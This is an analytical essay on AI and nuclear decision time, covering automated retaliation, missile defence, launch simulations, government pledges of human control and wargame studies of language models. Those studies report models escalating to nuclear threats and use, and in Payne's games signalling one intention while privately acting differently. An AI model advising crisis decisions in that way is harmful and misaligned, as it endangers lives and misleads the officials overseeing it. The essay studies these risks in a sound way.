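The MPs' answers fit the theory less well. Automation is supposed to work by making nuclear use seem more likely, but the MPs thought it equally likely under both threats and were still less willing to cross the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less certain about a machine, which nobody can bargain with, or expected that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey tested neither. The nine-point difference among the 117 MPs also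 amounts to only about 11 people.

The hardest part of such a threat is convincing the other side that the system is on, and a survey cannot reproduce that. In the survey's scenario, the respondents' own intelligence agencies told them it was on. In a real crisis, Putin could claim to have handed over control while keeping a secret off switch, and NATO would know he could be bluffing. Respondents also had no military advisers, no allies to consult and no chance to respond with a threat of their own. An MP who answers a questionnaire cautiously might vote differently after Estonians had started dying.

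The results show why the idea might tempt a leader. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) contrast Perimeter, which they consider basically defensive, with automation meant to protect an invasion. The offensive kind has to be public to work, and it would be more dangerous. The system in the survey would fire on a warning of conventional weapons, before any nuclear explosion. A false alarm like the one caused by the Norwegian rocket in 1995 could set it off. Russia has not joined the other nuclear powers that have pledged to keep people in control.

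### Ninety seconds to intercept

The case for automation is much stronger for shooting down missiles than for retaliating. A submarine can fire hours after an attack and still destroy the same targets, but an interceptor that launches too late can't stop the missile.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made this case for Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which is meant to include weapons in space. On a podcast covered in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he imagined a scenario in which there are only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and a person might not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at. He considered an automatic response low-risk "because it's in space" and because it would be aimed only at an incoming weapon.

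Suppose an interceptor travels at 5 kilometres a second, and that a person needs 20 seconds to approve a shot while software needs one. Within the 90 seconds, the interceptor could reach:

*(90 − 20) × 5 = 350 kilometres with a person approving*

*(90 − 1) × 5 = 445 kilometres with software alone*

The area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of the distance it can fly, so each one could cover about 60% more. These speeds are only illustrative, but they show why designers of a shield want to save even a few seconds.

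Such a system can still involve people. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* distinguishes a person in the loop, who has to approve each target, from a person on the loop, who can stop an automatic action but does not have to approve it. An officer could switch the shield on when an attack seemed likely and then supervise it, but in 90 seconds the officer could stop only the most obvious mistakes.

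A mistaken interception would usually do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, but Michael's phrase "it's in space" leaves out several dangers. If the target was a satellite that Russia or China used to detect missile launches, their officers might think the United States was blinding them before an attack. NORAD would have assumed the same under its own crisis rules. The target might also be a test missile or a space rocket still climbing over its own country, whose government could see the interception as an act of war. Closer to the ground, it might be a crewed aircraft, like the British Tornado that a Patriot missile shot down in 2003.

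A shield that works perfectly can also make a rival more anxious. As with Reagan's shield in the 1980s, Russian or Chinese planners might fear that the United States would strike first and use its defences against the few missiles that survived. That would give them a reason to launch on warning. O'Brien thinks Russia's new gliders and cruise missiles are largely a response to this fear, since Putin has said they are meant to get past missile defences. Golden Dome could therefore give American leaders more time to decide but Russian and Chinese leaders less.

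### Michael's question to Anthropic

Missile defence also became part of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December 2025 Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's ban on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during such an attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract language the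 company had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* instead puts the meeting in January 2026 and describes an intercontinental ballistic missile. A defence official summarised Amodei's answer as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. Anthropic again denied this. Michael may have raised the question more than once, since he said the negotiations lasted three months, or one account may have the date wrong.

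No published recording or transcript settles what Amodei said, but Michael's own account on the podcast supports Anthropic on the main point. He recalled that the company offered an exception when he described the Chinese hypersonic missile, and another for a drone swarm. He complained that he could not predict every exception the military would need over the next 20 years.

Anthropic's position is consistent if the company judges each use by how much harm a mistake would do. Amodei argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but an unreliable interceptor may still be better than none when a missile is 90 seconds away. None of these accounts explains what a language model would do in those 90 seconds, when the work would mostly be tracking and aiming.

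## Do people and AI models decide differently when time is short?

A president with a missile warning would have a few minutes to decide, rather than the 90 seconds in Michael's scenario. Critics of launch on warning have argued since the 1980s that people judge badly when they have so little time. McDermott (2026) expects AI and hypersonic missiles to add to the pressure. A direct test of the critics' claim would give two groups the same crisis and let one think for longer. The main experiments on nuclear decisions have instead put everyone under similar pressure or changed the options people could choose from.

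### President for a quarter of an hour

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, named after the card that carries a president's launch codes. Weiner explained in *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making* (2020) that they chose a crisis involving land-based missiles because these missiles are linked to launch on warning. Other research had suggested that people under stress fall back on emotion and past experience.

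In *15 minutes to save the world*, Borger (2021) described for the Guardian his turn in a simulation that starts in the Oval Office. A siren sounded, and an officer took him to an underground room. A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 Russian missiles, probably aimed at the American silos, and that about 2 million Americans would die. His national security adviser was stuck in traffic. A general pointed to a clock showing 12 minutes and 44 seconds and warned that the United States would lose all its land-based missiles if he had not decided by the time it reached zero.

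A military aide then gave Borger three plans. The smallest would hit Russian silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, killing 5 to 15 million people. A larger attack on Russian forces would kill 10 to 25 million, and a third plan, which also targeted war industries and the Russian leadership, would kill 30 to 45 million. Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning, and his aides could not rule it out. He rejected all three plans and ordered an attack that would begin only after missiles had landed.

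Most people chose differently. Kütt told Borger that most had picked an escalatory option and very few had decided not to respond. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles says two-thirds launched. The two descriptions don't quite match, perhaps because Kütt spoke before the study had finished, or because some people, like Borger, refused to launch on warning but still ordered a response. Borger had 15 minutes from the alarm, but Riles mentions seven or eight minutes to decide. That figure may exclude the briefing or come from another version of the exercise.

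Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which worked with Weiner and Kütt, says that they collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. Neither its project page nor Riles's summary gives the number of participants, which affects how much weight the two-thirds can bear. The usual margin of error is:

*1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ number of people)*

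With 30 people, the margin of error would be 17 percentage points either way, so the true share could be as low as half. With 150 people, it would be about 8 points. Outside researchers should be able to settle this, because Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited transcripts of the sessions and the interviews afterwards, for release on 1 December 2025.

The result doesn't show that the clock made people launch. In a seminar abstract, Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes the study as one experiment and two sets of controlled observations, but mentions no group with a longer countdown. Someone who believed in retaliation might have launched even with an hour to think. The clock was also only one source of pressure. An aide asked Borger how he would face the country if he failed to respond, and he would not have been able to reach Vladimir Putin in the simulation.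 The best hint that haste mattered is Weiner's impression that some participants picked an option just to get the experience over with.

Global Zero helped pay for the project and promoted de-alerting when officials first tried the simulation, in Munich in 2020. This is a good reason for another team to repeat the study, but it doesn't justify dismissing the results. Using inexperienced volunteers may also be less of a weakness than it seems because, according to Borger, the researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill.

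### The option nobody listed

The three plans on the desk did not include holding fire. A president can always refuse to launch, but Weiner suspected that a person in a crisis might not think of it. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) describes the survey experiment she used to test this. More people declined to launch when the list included that option, and some of them would otherwise have chosen the attack with the fewest deaths.

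Weiner concluded that these people had wanted to hold fire all along but had lacked the presence of mind to ask. Putting restraint on an official list may also have made it look more respectable. Either way, some people in the virtual bunker may have launched because of the options they were given rather than the short time they had. More time would help a president who used it to think of a fourth option, but an adviser could read one out in seconds.

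People's choices can also shift without time pressure. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults online in autumn 2024 about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States would win even without a nuclear strike. Respondents could continue the war or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. Half of the surveys put the strike's death toll at 100,000 civilians and half at 2 million. Projected American losses ranged from 100 to 40,000 troops, and one version gave no number.

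Support for a strike grew with the number of troops it would save, and was already significant at 100. According to Scientific American, when respondents later saw both strikes side by side, people who had preferred to continue the war often switched to the strike that killed 100,000, because it now looked like the better of the two. If comparing options can change people's choices that much when no missiles are on the way, a longer deadline would not by itself protect a president from a badly framed choice.

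The stress of a crisis may also affect decisions, but it is hard to predict how. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, a paper on drivers who have to choose whom to hit, reviews two earlier experiments on whether people will sacrifice one person to save several. In the first, participants wearing headsets made the sacrifice about 90% of the time, a rate similar to that of people who read the dilemma as text, but those with stronger emotional reactions were less likely to make it. In the second, people who saw the dilemma in 3D graphics on a screen were both more emotional and more willing to make the sacrifice than those who read it as text. The traffic paper also examined time pressure, but choosing whom to hit while driving is very different from judging whether a missile warning is real.

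*People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a review of 256 articles, found only some evidence that research on the subject had moved beyond isolated studies. For now, the claim that short deadlines make leaders more likely to launch has more support from the history of false alarms, in which officers needed minutes to find each error, than from experiments on how people choose.

### Language models at war

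Language models are easier to test than presidents because researchers can put them through hundreds of simulated crises. Two studies from 2024 tested how models act in a crisis, though neither was mainly about time. Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered their answers.

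*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) came closer. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. One country had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who liked risk. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

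On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move and stated how confident it was. It then chose a public signal of what it intended and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions.

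The simulation also created accidents by occasionally replacing a model's action with a more escalatory one. Only the model whose action had been replaced knew it was a mistake, so its opponent had to decide whether to believe any explanation. Moscow would have faced a similar decision if an American false alarm had gone further.

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline that the models knew about.

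| | Open-ended games | Deadline games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4's wins against other models | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2's wins | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash's wins | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Claude's highest action, median game | About 850 | About 850 |
| GPT-5.2's highest action, median game | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
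| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |

On Payne's scale, nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations, starts at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450, and threats of a strategic nuclear strike at 850. GPT-5.2 went from posturing (175) in a typical open-ended game to threatening the enemy's homeland (900) in a typical deadline game. The scale only ranks the actions, so 900 is not about five times as bad as 175.

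In one deadline game, Regime Survival, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and sometimes did less than it had signalled. On turn 18 it signalled a level of 350 but acted at 80. Gemini predicted from this pattern that GPT-5.2 would launch a conventional attack on the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, scored at 725, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war.

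GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in one other game, also by accident, after choosing to give a final nuclear warning. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game called First Strike. Claude never reached it. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, but no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, in about 7% of moves. Weiner's respondents, by contrast, became more peaceful when they saw a peaceful option on the list.

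### What the deadline changed

In Payne's games, a deadline determined when the result became final. It changed what the models stood to lose by waiting, but it did not reduce their time to think, because they went through the same three stages on each turn with or without a deadline.

Suppose a model on the last turn is certain to lose if it holds back and has a 10% chance of winning if it launches. If a win is worth 1 and any kind of defeat is worth 0, launching is better:

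*0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1*

Now suppose that a launch which fails leads to a nuclear war worth −10. Launching becomes a terrible choice:

*0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.9*

Half of the deadline games ended in the last two turns or at the deadline itself, two of them with nuclear strikes on the last turn. That pattern fits a gamble by the losing side better than it fits confusion or haste. A player who thinks only about the final score will gamble at the deadline, but a leader who expects to live in the country afterwards has much more reason not to.

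The result is still relevant to launch on warning, because a president who expects to lose the silo missiles faces the same kind of deadline. The general in Weiner and Kütt's simulation makes this threat. But the result supports Ashton Carter's point about "use 'em or lose 'em" more than the computer scientists' point about having time to find an error. De-alerting would address the pressure to launch before the missiles are lost, while faster analysis of the warning would address only the shortage of time to find an error.

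During the Regime Survival game, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure and the threat to its survival risked pushing its assessments towards "worst-case interpretations". This is at most weak evidence that time pressure affected its decisions, because a model's account of its reasoning may not describe what caused its choice.

### How far to trust 21 games

The win rates look dramatic partly because they rest on so few games. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, all of them with deadlines. If those six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, the chance that none would land in the four open-ended ones is:

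*6/12 × 5/11 × 4/10 × 3/9 = 3%*

That is only somewhat unlikely, especially as Payne looked at several models and many measures. The two swings are also not independent evidence, since three of Claude's four defeats under a deadline were to GPT-5.2. But a change of opponents cannot explain the reversal, because Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three of their games with deadlines.

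Win rates are a poor measure of escalation. Claude escalated to about the same level with and without a deadline, but its opponents changed more, and its win rate fell by two-thirds. In a 12-turn game called Standoff, Claude was far ahead on territory at turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. The change in GPT-5.2's escalation is therefore a stronger finding than the change in win rates. Game length does not explain that change, because the open-ended games lasted about twice as long and gave GPT-5.2 more chances to escalate.

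The difference might come from the scenarios rather than the deadlines. Payne gave deadlines to some scenarios and left others open-ended, instead of running each scenario both ways. The scenarios with deadlines included Regime Survival and one about the fear of a first strike, while the open-ended ones included a dispute over an alliance and a shift of power between the two countries. A model might escalate because its government is about to fall, with or without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects, but thinks timing is the better explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. His argument would be more convincing if the two groups of scenarios had been equally threatening.

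### The same question five times

The *Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* is much larger and much simpler. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend one action from a fixed list. In the escalation scenarios, the options were to do nothing further, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. They varied the wording and the country in the leading role to turn the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

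The models chose a nuclear option in some of their answers on escalation, from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. GLM threatened nuclear force in 22% of its answers. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, which it did in 58%.

Payne's games seem far more violent, since each model reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64% to 86% of its appearances. Some of the gap comes from counting. A game gives a model many chances to escalate, and Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If a model had an 8% chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn, independently of the others, the chance that it would do so at least once in a game would be:

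*1 − 0.92¹⁶ = 74%*

At 23% a turn, the chance would be 98%. Those figures are close to Payne's finding that the models made nuclear signals in 93% to 100% of their appearances. For actual use, at 1.9% a turn, the same calculation gives about 26%, well below his figures. His figures for use are somewhat inflated because they count any model that passed 450 on the scale, including one that only threatened a strategic strike. But some of the gap is probably also due to opponents that keep escalating, which are absent when a model answers a single question.

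Jensen and colleagues also varied how threatening the situation sounded. In some versions they added a sentence saying that the country's survival was in danger and another raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. With these additions, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often. The two sentences always appeared together, so their effects can't be separated, and the study didn't vary time. But the results make the problem with Payne's scenarios more serious, because some models became more willing to choose nuclear options when the story changed and no clock was involved. The country also mattered, since seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

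The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. Jensen and colleagues had shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness, so a certain amount of disagreement was to be expected. A model can be fairly steady and still produce that result. If it picked its favourite answer 84.5% of the time on every prompt, all five answers would match that favourite in 43% of cases:

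*0.845⁵ = 0.43*

A second run of the same crisis in Payne's games might therefore have ended differently, especially because one unusual move can change every later turn.

A researcher could test whether models choose differently with less time to think by limiting how much reasoning they write before answering. Jensen and colleagues gave every prompt the same limit of 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for the reasoning and the answer together. Lowering that limit for half of the runs would separate the effect of less thinking time from the effect of a frightening story, which neither study did.

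The inconsistency matters more directly when a hurried officer asks a model for advice. An officer who sees only one answer cannot tell that another run might recommend something else, and automation bias may discourage a second try. Running the question five times in parallel would take little longer than running it once, and if the answers differed, the officer would at least know that the advice was unreliable.

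## Do government promises of human control protect decision time?

Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep a human in the loop, but none of their promises mentions time. An officer who follows a model's advice still counts as a human in the loop. Suppose software merges the warning data and reports an attack, but nobody can find out how it reached that conclusion. Most of the promises would allow a president with two minutes to decide to approve a launch based on that report.

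### What seven governments have promised

The Arms Control Association has collected the official statements. The table compares their wording with the two-minute launch.

| Statement | Operative words | Would the two-minute launch comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Yes |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Arguably |
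| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes |
| Pakistan, replying to a UN resolution of December 2024 | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Depends on "meaningful" |
| China, November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" | Yes |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Yes |
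| United States, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Arguably |
| Russia, May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Arguably |

SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, reported in June 2025 that just over half of the nuclear-armed states, presumably five of the nine, had explicitly promised human control. India and Russia have since made their own statements, and Jensen and colleagues now count seven. North Korea and Israel have made none. Israel could hardly make such a promise because it has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

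Two of the seven commitments are weaker than the rest. Pakistan called human control a principle it supports and urged others to endorse it, which is less than a promise about its own forces. Russia did not join the other powers' statements, and its report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty describes what it says it already does.

The joint statement of August 2022 has the strongest wording because the word "informing" extends human control to the warning as well as the launch. Pakistan endorsed the same language at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. A critic could argue that a warning nobody can examine breaks this promise, but a government could answer that a person was involved because an officer switched the software on and passed on its result. The understanding between Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president who approves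 a launch after two minutes would still satisfy it.

The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop does not help either, because it does not require the operator to understand why the machine recommended a target. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found broad agreement on keeping human control but differing views on how to do so. Russia has opposed putting "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. An agreement covering AI assessments that nobody can examine would need terms like these.

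China shows how a state can keep its promise while decision time shrinks. It affirmed human control in 2024 and again in November 2025. A month later, the Pentagon described a Chinese posture of firing back before the first incoming missile explodes. If that description is right, people will still decide whether to fire, but they will have only minutes.

The United States has also become less willing to put the promise into international agreements. Kimball (2026) notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that a 2023 American draft declaration on military AI included the language about informing and executing nuclear decisions, but the published version omits it. Horowitz reports that sixty countries have endorsed the declaration.

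### Congress and the United Nations

Congress wrote a version of the principle into the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638 makes it American policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy covers the steps after the president has decided. It would stop software from sending a launch order by itself, but the two-minute launch would comply because the section does not cover the warning that led to the decision.

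The UN General Assembly went further on 1 December 2025, when it adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) demands human control and oversight of the whole command and communications system. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not by itself start a decision to use nuclear weapons.

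The preamble warns that AI could lead to "shortened action and response windows", which is close to what decision compression means. But the resolution sets no minimum time, and it asks governments to report on their safeguards only on a voluntary basis and "without prejudice to national security". If nobody can examine the software, the two-minute launch might fail the resolution's demand for oversight, but the resolution is not binding.

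No nuclear-weapon state voted for the resolution (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an article from ORF, an Indian research institute. China, India and Pakistan apparently abstained. The American, British and French votes look odd because the resolution takes note of their own promises of human control.

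The United States did explain its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats objected to "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Mennesson and Harjani connect the nuclear votes to an older reluctance to accept rules on the use of nuclear weapons. The breadth of the demand may also have mattered, since a government might not want other countries asking how closely people oversee the computers that already filter its warning data.

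The votes do not show that these governments plan to automate a launch. India made its own promise about two months after the resolution passed, and Ballawar (2026) argues in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* that the two texts express the same basic conviction. Governments seem more willing to make such a promise in their own words than to accept the United Nations' wording. The resolution put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session.

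The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have turned the separate statements into a joint commitment. The American, Russian and French reports to the conference all mentioned human control, but the conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Kimball blames the five nuclear powers in the treaty, which insisted on removing any commitment to start disarmament negotiations. He said in July that they had not held sustained talks on how to put a human in the loop in practice. In June, Scharre and Depp called the promises made since 2024 "modest progress".

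### What a rule about time would need

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Strategic Air Command did something like this after the false alarms of June 1980, when it ordered its duty officer to check the sensor data before alerting the bomber crews.

A rule protecting decision time would need to be just as specific, defining when the review starts, how long it lasts and what evidence the person must be able to examine. It would also have to forbid a launch until the review was over, even if the warheads were due to land first. Without this condition, officers could shorten the review whenever an attack seemed close, which is when a false warning is most dangerous.

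The minutes show why governments would find this hard to accept. An American president facing land-based missiles has about eight minutes for assessment, conference and decision. If assessment and conference took three minutes, a guaranteed five minutes for the president would just fit:

*8 − 3 − 5 = 0 minutes to spare*

A ten-minute guarantee would not fit even if the assessment were instant:

*8 − 10 = −2 minutes*

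Even a four-minute guarantee would be too long against a missile fired from a submarine near the coast. Any guarantee above eight minutes would mean giving up launch on warning. A two-minute guarantee would still allow launch on warning, but it would also permit the launch in the example.

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, and he regards national policies as inadequate because governments can change them. A president could likewise waive a written minimum review time during an alarm, but not a delay built into the missiles, so in practice a strict minimum requires de-alerting.

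### Proposals that go further

Some of the other proposals need a treaty, while a government could adopt others alone.

| Proposal | How a rival could check it | Why a state might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review | It could confirm that a review took place, but not what the reviewers found | The findings would list the system's weaknesses |
| Minimum review time | Inspectors could check a delay built into silo missiles, but not a written procedure | A long minimum would end launch on warning |
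| Warning channel without AI | Visitors could see separate equipment, but not whether officers would use it in a crisis | Inspections could reveal what the sensors can and cannot detect |
| Crisis communication link | Both sides could exchange test messages every day | A rival could use the link to deceive or to stall |
| Shared tests of warning software | Observers could watch both sides' software judge the same events | Errors would show an enemy how to fool the software |

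Fail-safe reviews are the easiest measure to start because they need no agreement with a rival. They are independent, periodic examinations of how well a state's nuclear systems resist accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for new reviews in every nuclear-armed country. It questioned what human control means once AI has shortened deadlines so much that people have to rely on AI to meet them.

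Earlier reviews could assume that equipment mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test it adequately, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that either assumption holds for AI. It also says that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officers do not understand the models, so a review team would need both kinds of expert.

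The reviewers would also have to look beyond the launch system. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. An intelligence summary could affect a president's judgment of a warning without being part of nuclear command.

A good review would measure decision time as well as equipment. Reviewers could insert false alarms into exercises and record how long officers took to find the error and how often they rejected the software's assessment. Militaries may not want outsiders to see the results, although William Odom asked for an outside commission in 1980. The Arms Control Association now wants regular reports on AI in nuclear operations and independent audits. Kimball wants governments to report to a standing international group of experts, but the group would depend on what each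 government chose to tell it.

Kimball also wants "firebreaks" that stop any step towards nuclear use without a person's approval. For example, he would keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from the authority to launch. This would prevent a machine from firing missiles by itself, but it would not prevent the two-minute launch, because the president would still be acting on the software's conclusion.

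An independent warning channel would do more in that case. The president's advisers could compare the AI assessment with satellite and radar reports that had not passed through the software. The comparison takes minutes and requires people who can still read the raw data. If officers rarely practised, everyone might rely on the software even though the channel still formally existed.

Crisis links are the easiest to verify, since each side knows at once whether its message arrived. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963. A link could help a government explain an accidental launch, or warn that its own forces were reacting to a false alarm. It is less useful for checking whether a warning of attack is real, because a country that had attacked might also deny it. Messages also have to reach the right people, and Norway's advance notice of its 1995 rocket launch did not.

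Shared tests would be the most informative and probably the hardest to arrange. Suppose two countries wanted evidence that their software wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless event in 1,000. A program that was only that good would still have a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without an error:

*0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05*

So the countries would need about 3,000 perfect results to be reasonably confident. At 100 suspicious events a year, collecting 3,000 real ones would take 30 years. They would have to use simulated events instead and agree that the simulations were realistic, which could mean revealing what their sensors detect. Even then, each side could bring one version of its software to the tests and use another at home. Exchanging testing methods or testing on public records of space launches would be safer, but neither would prove much about the secret systems.

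A state's willingness to accept limits that slow its decisions probably depends on how safe it thinks its weapons are. Horowitz expects countries that are confident their forces would survive a first strike to take fewer risks with AI than countries that are not. SIPRI warns that military uses of AI could push a nuclear-armed state towards launch on warning to preserve deterrence. A government that doubts its forces would survive has the most to gain from slowing its rival's decisions, but also the strongest reason to refuse a rule that slows its own.
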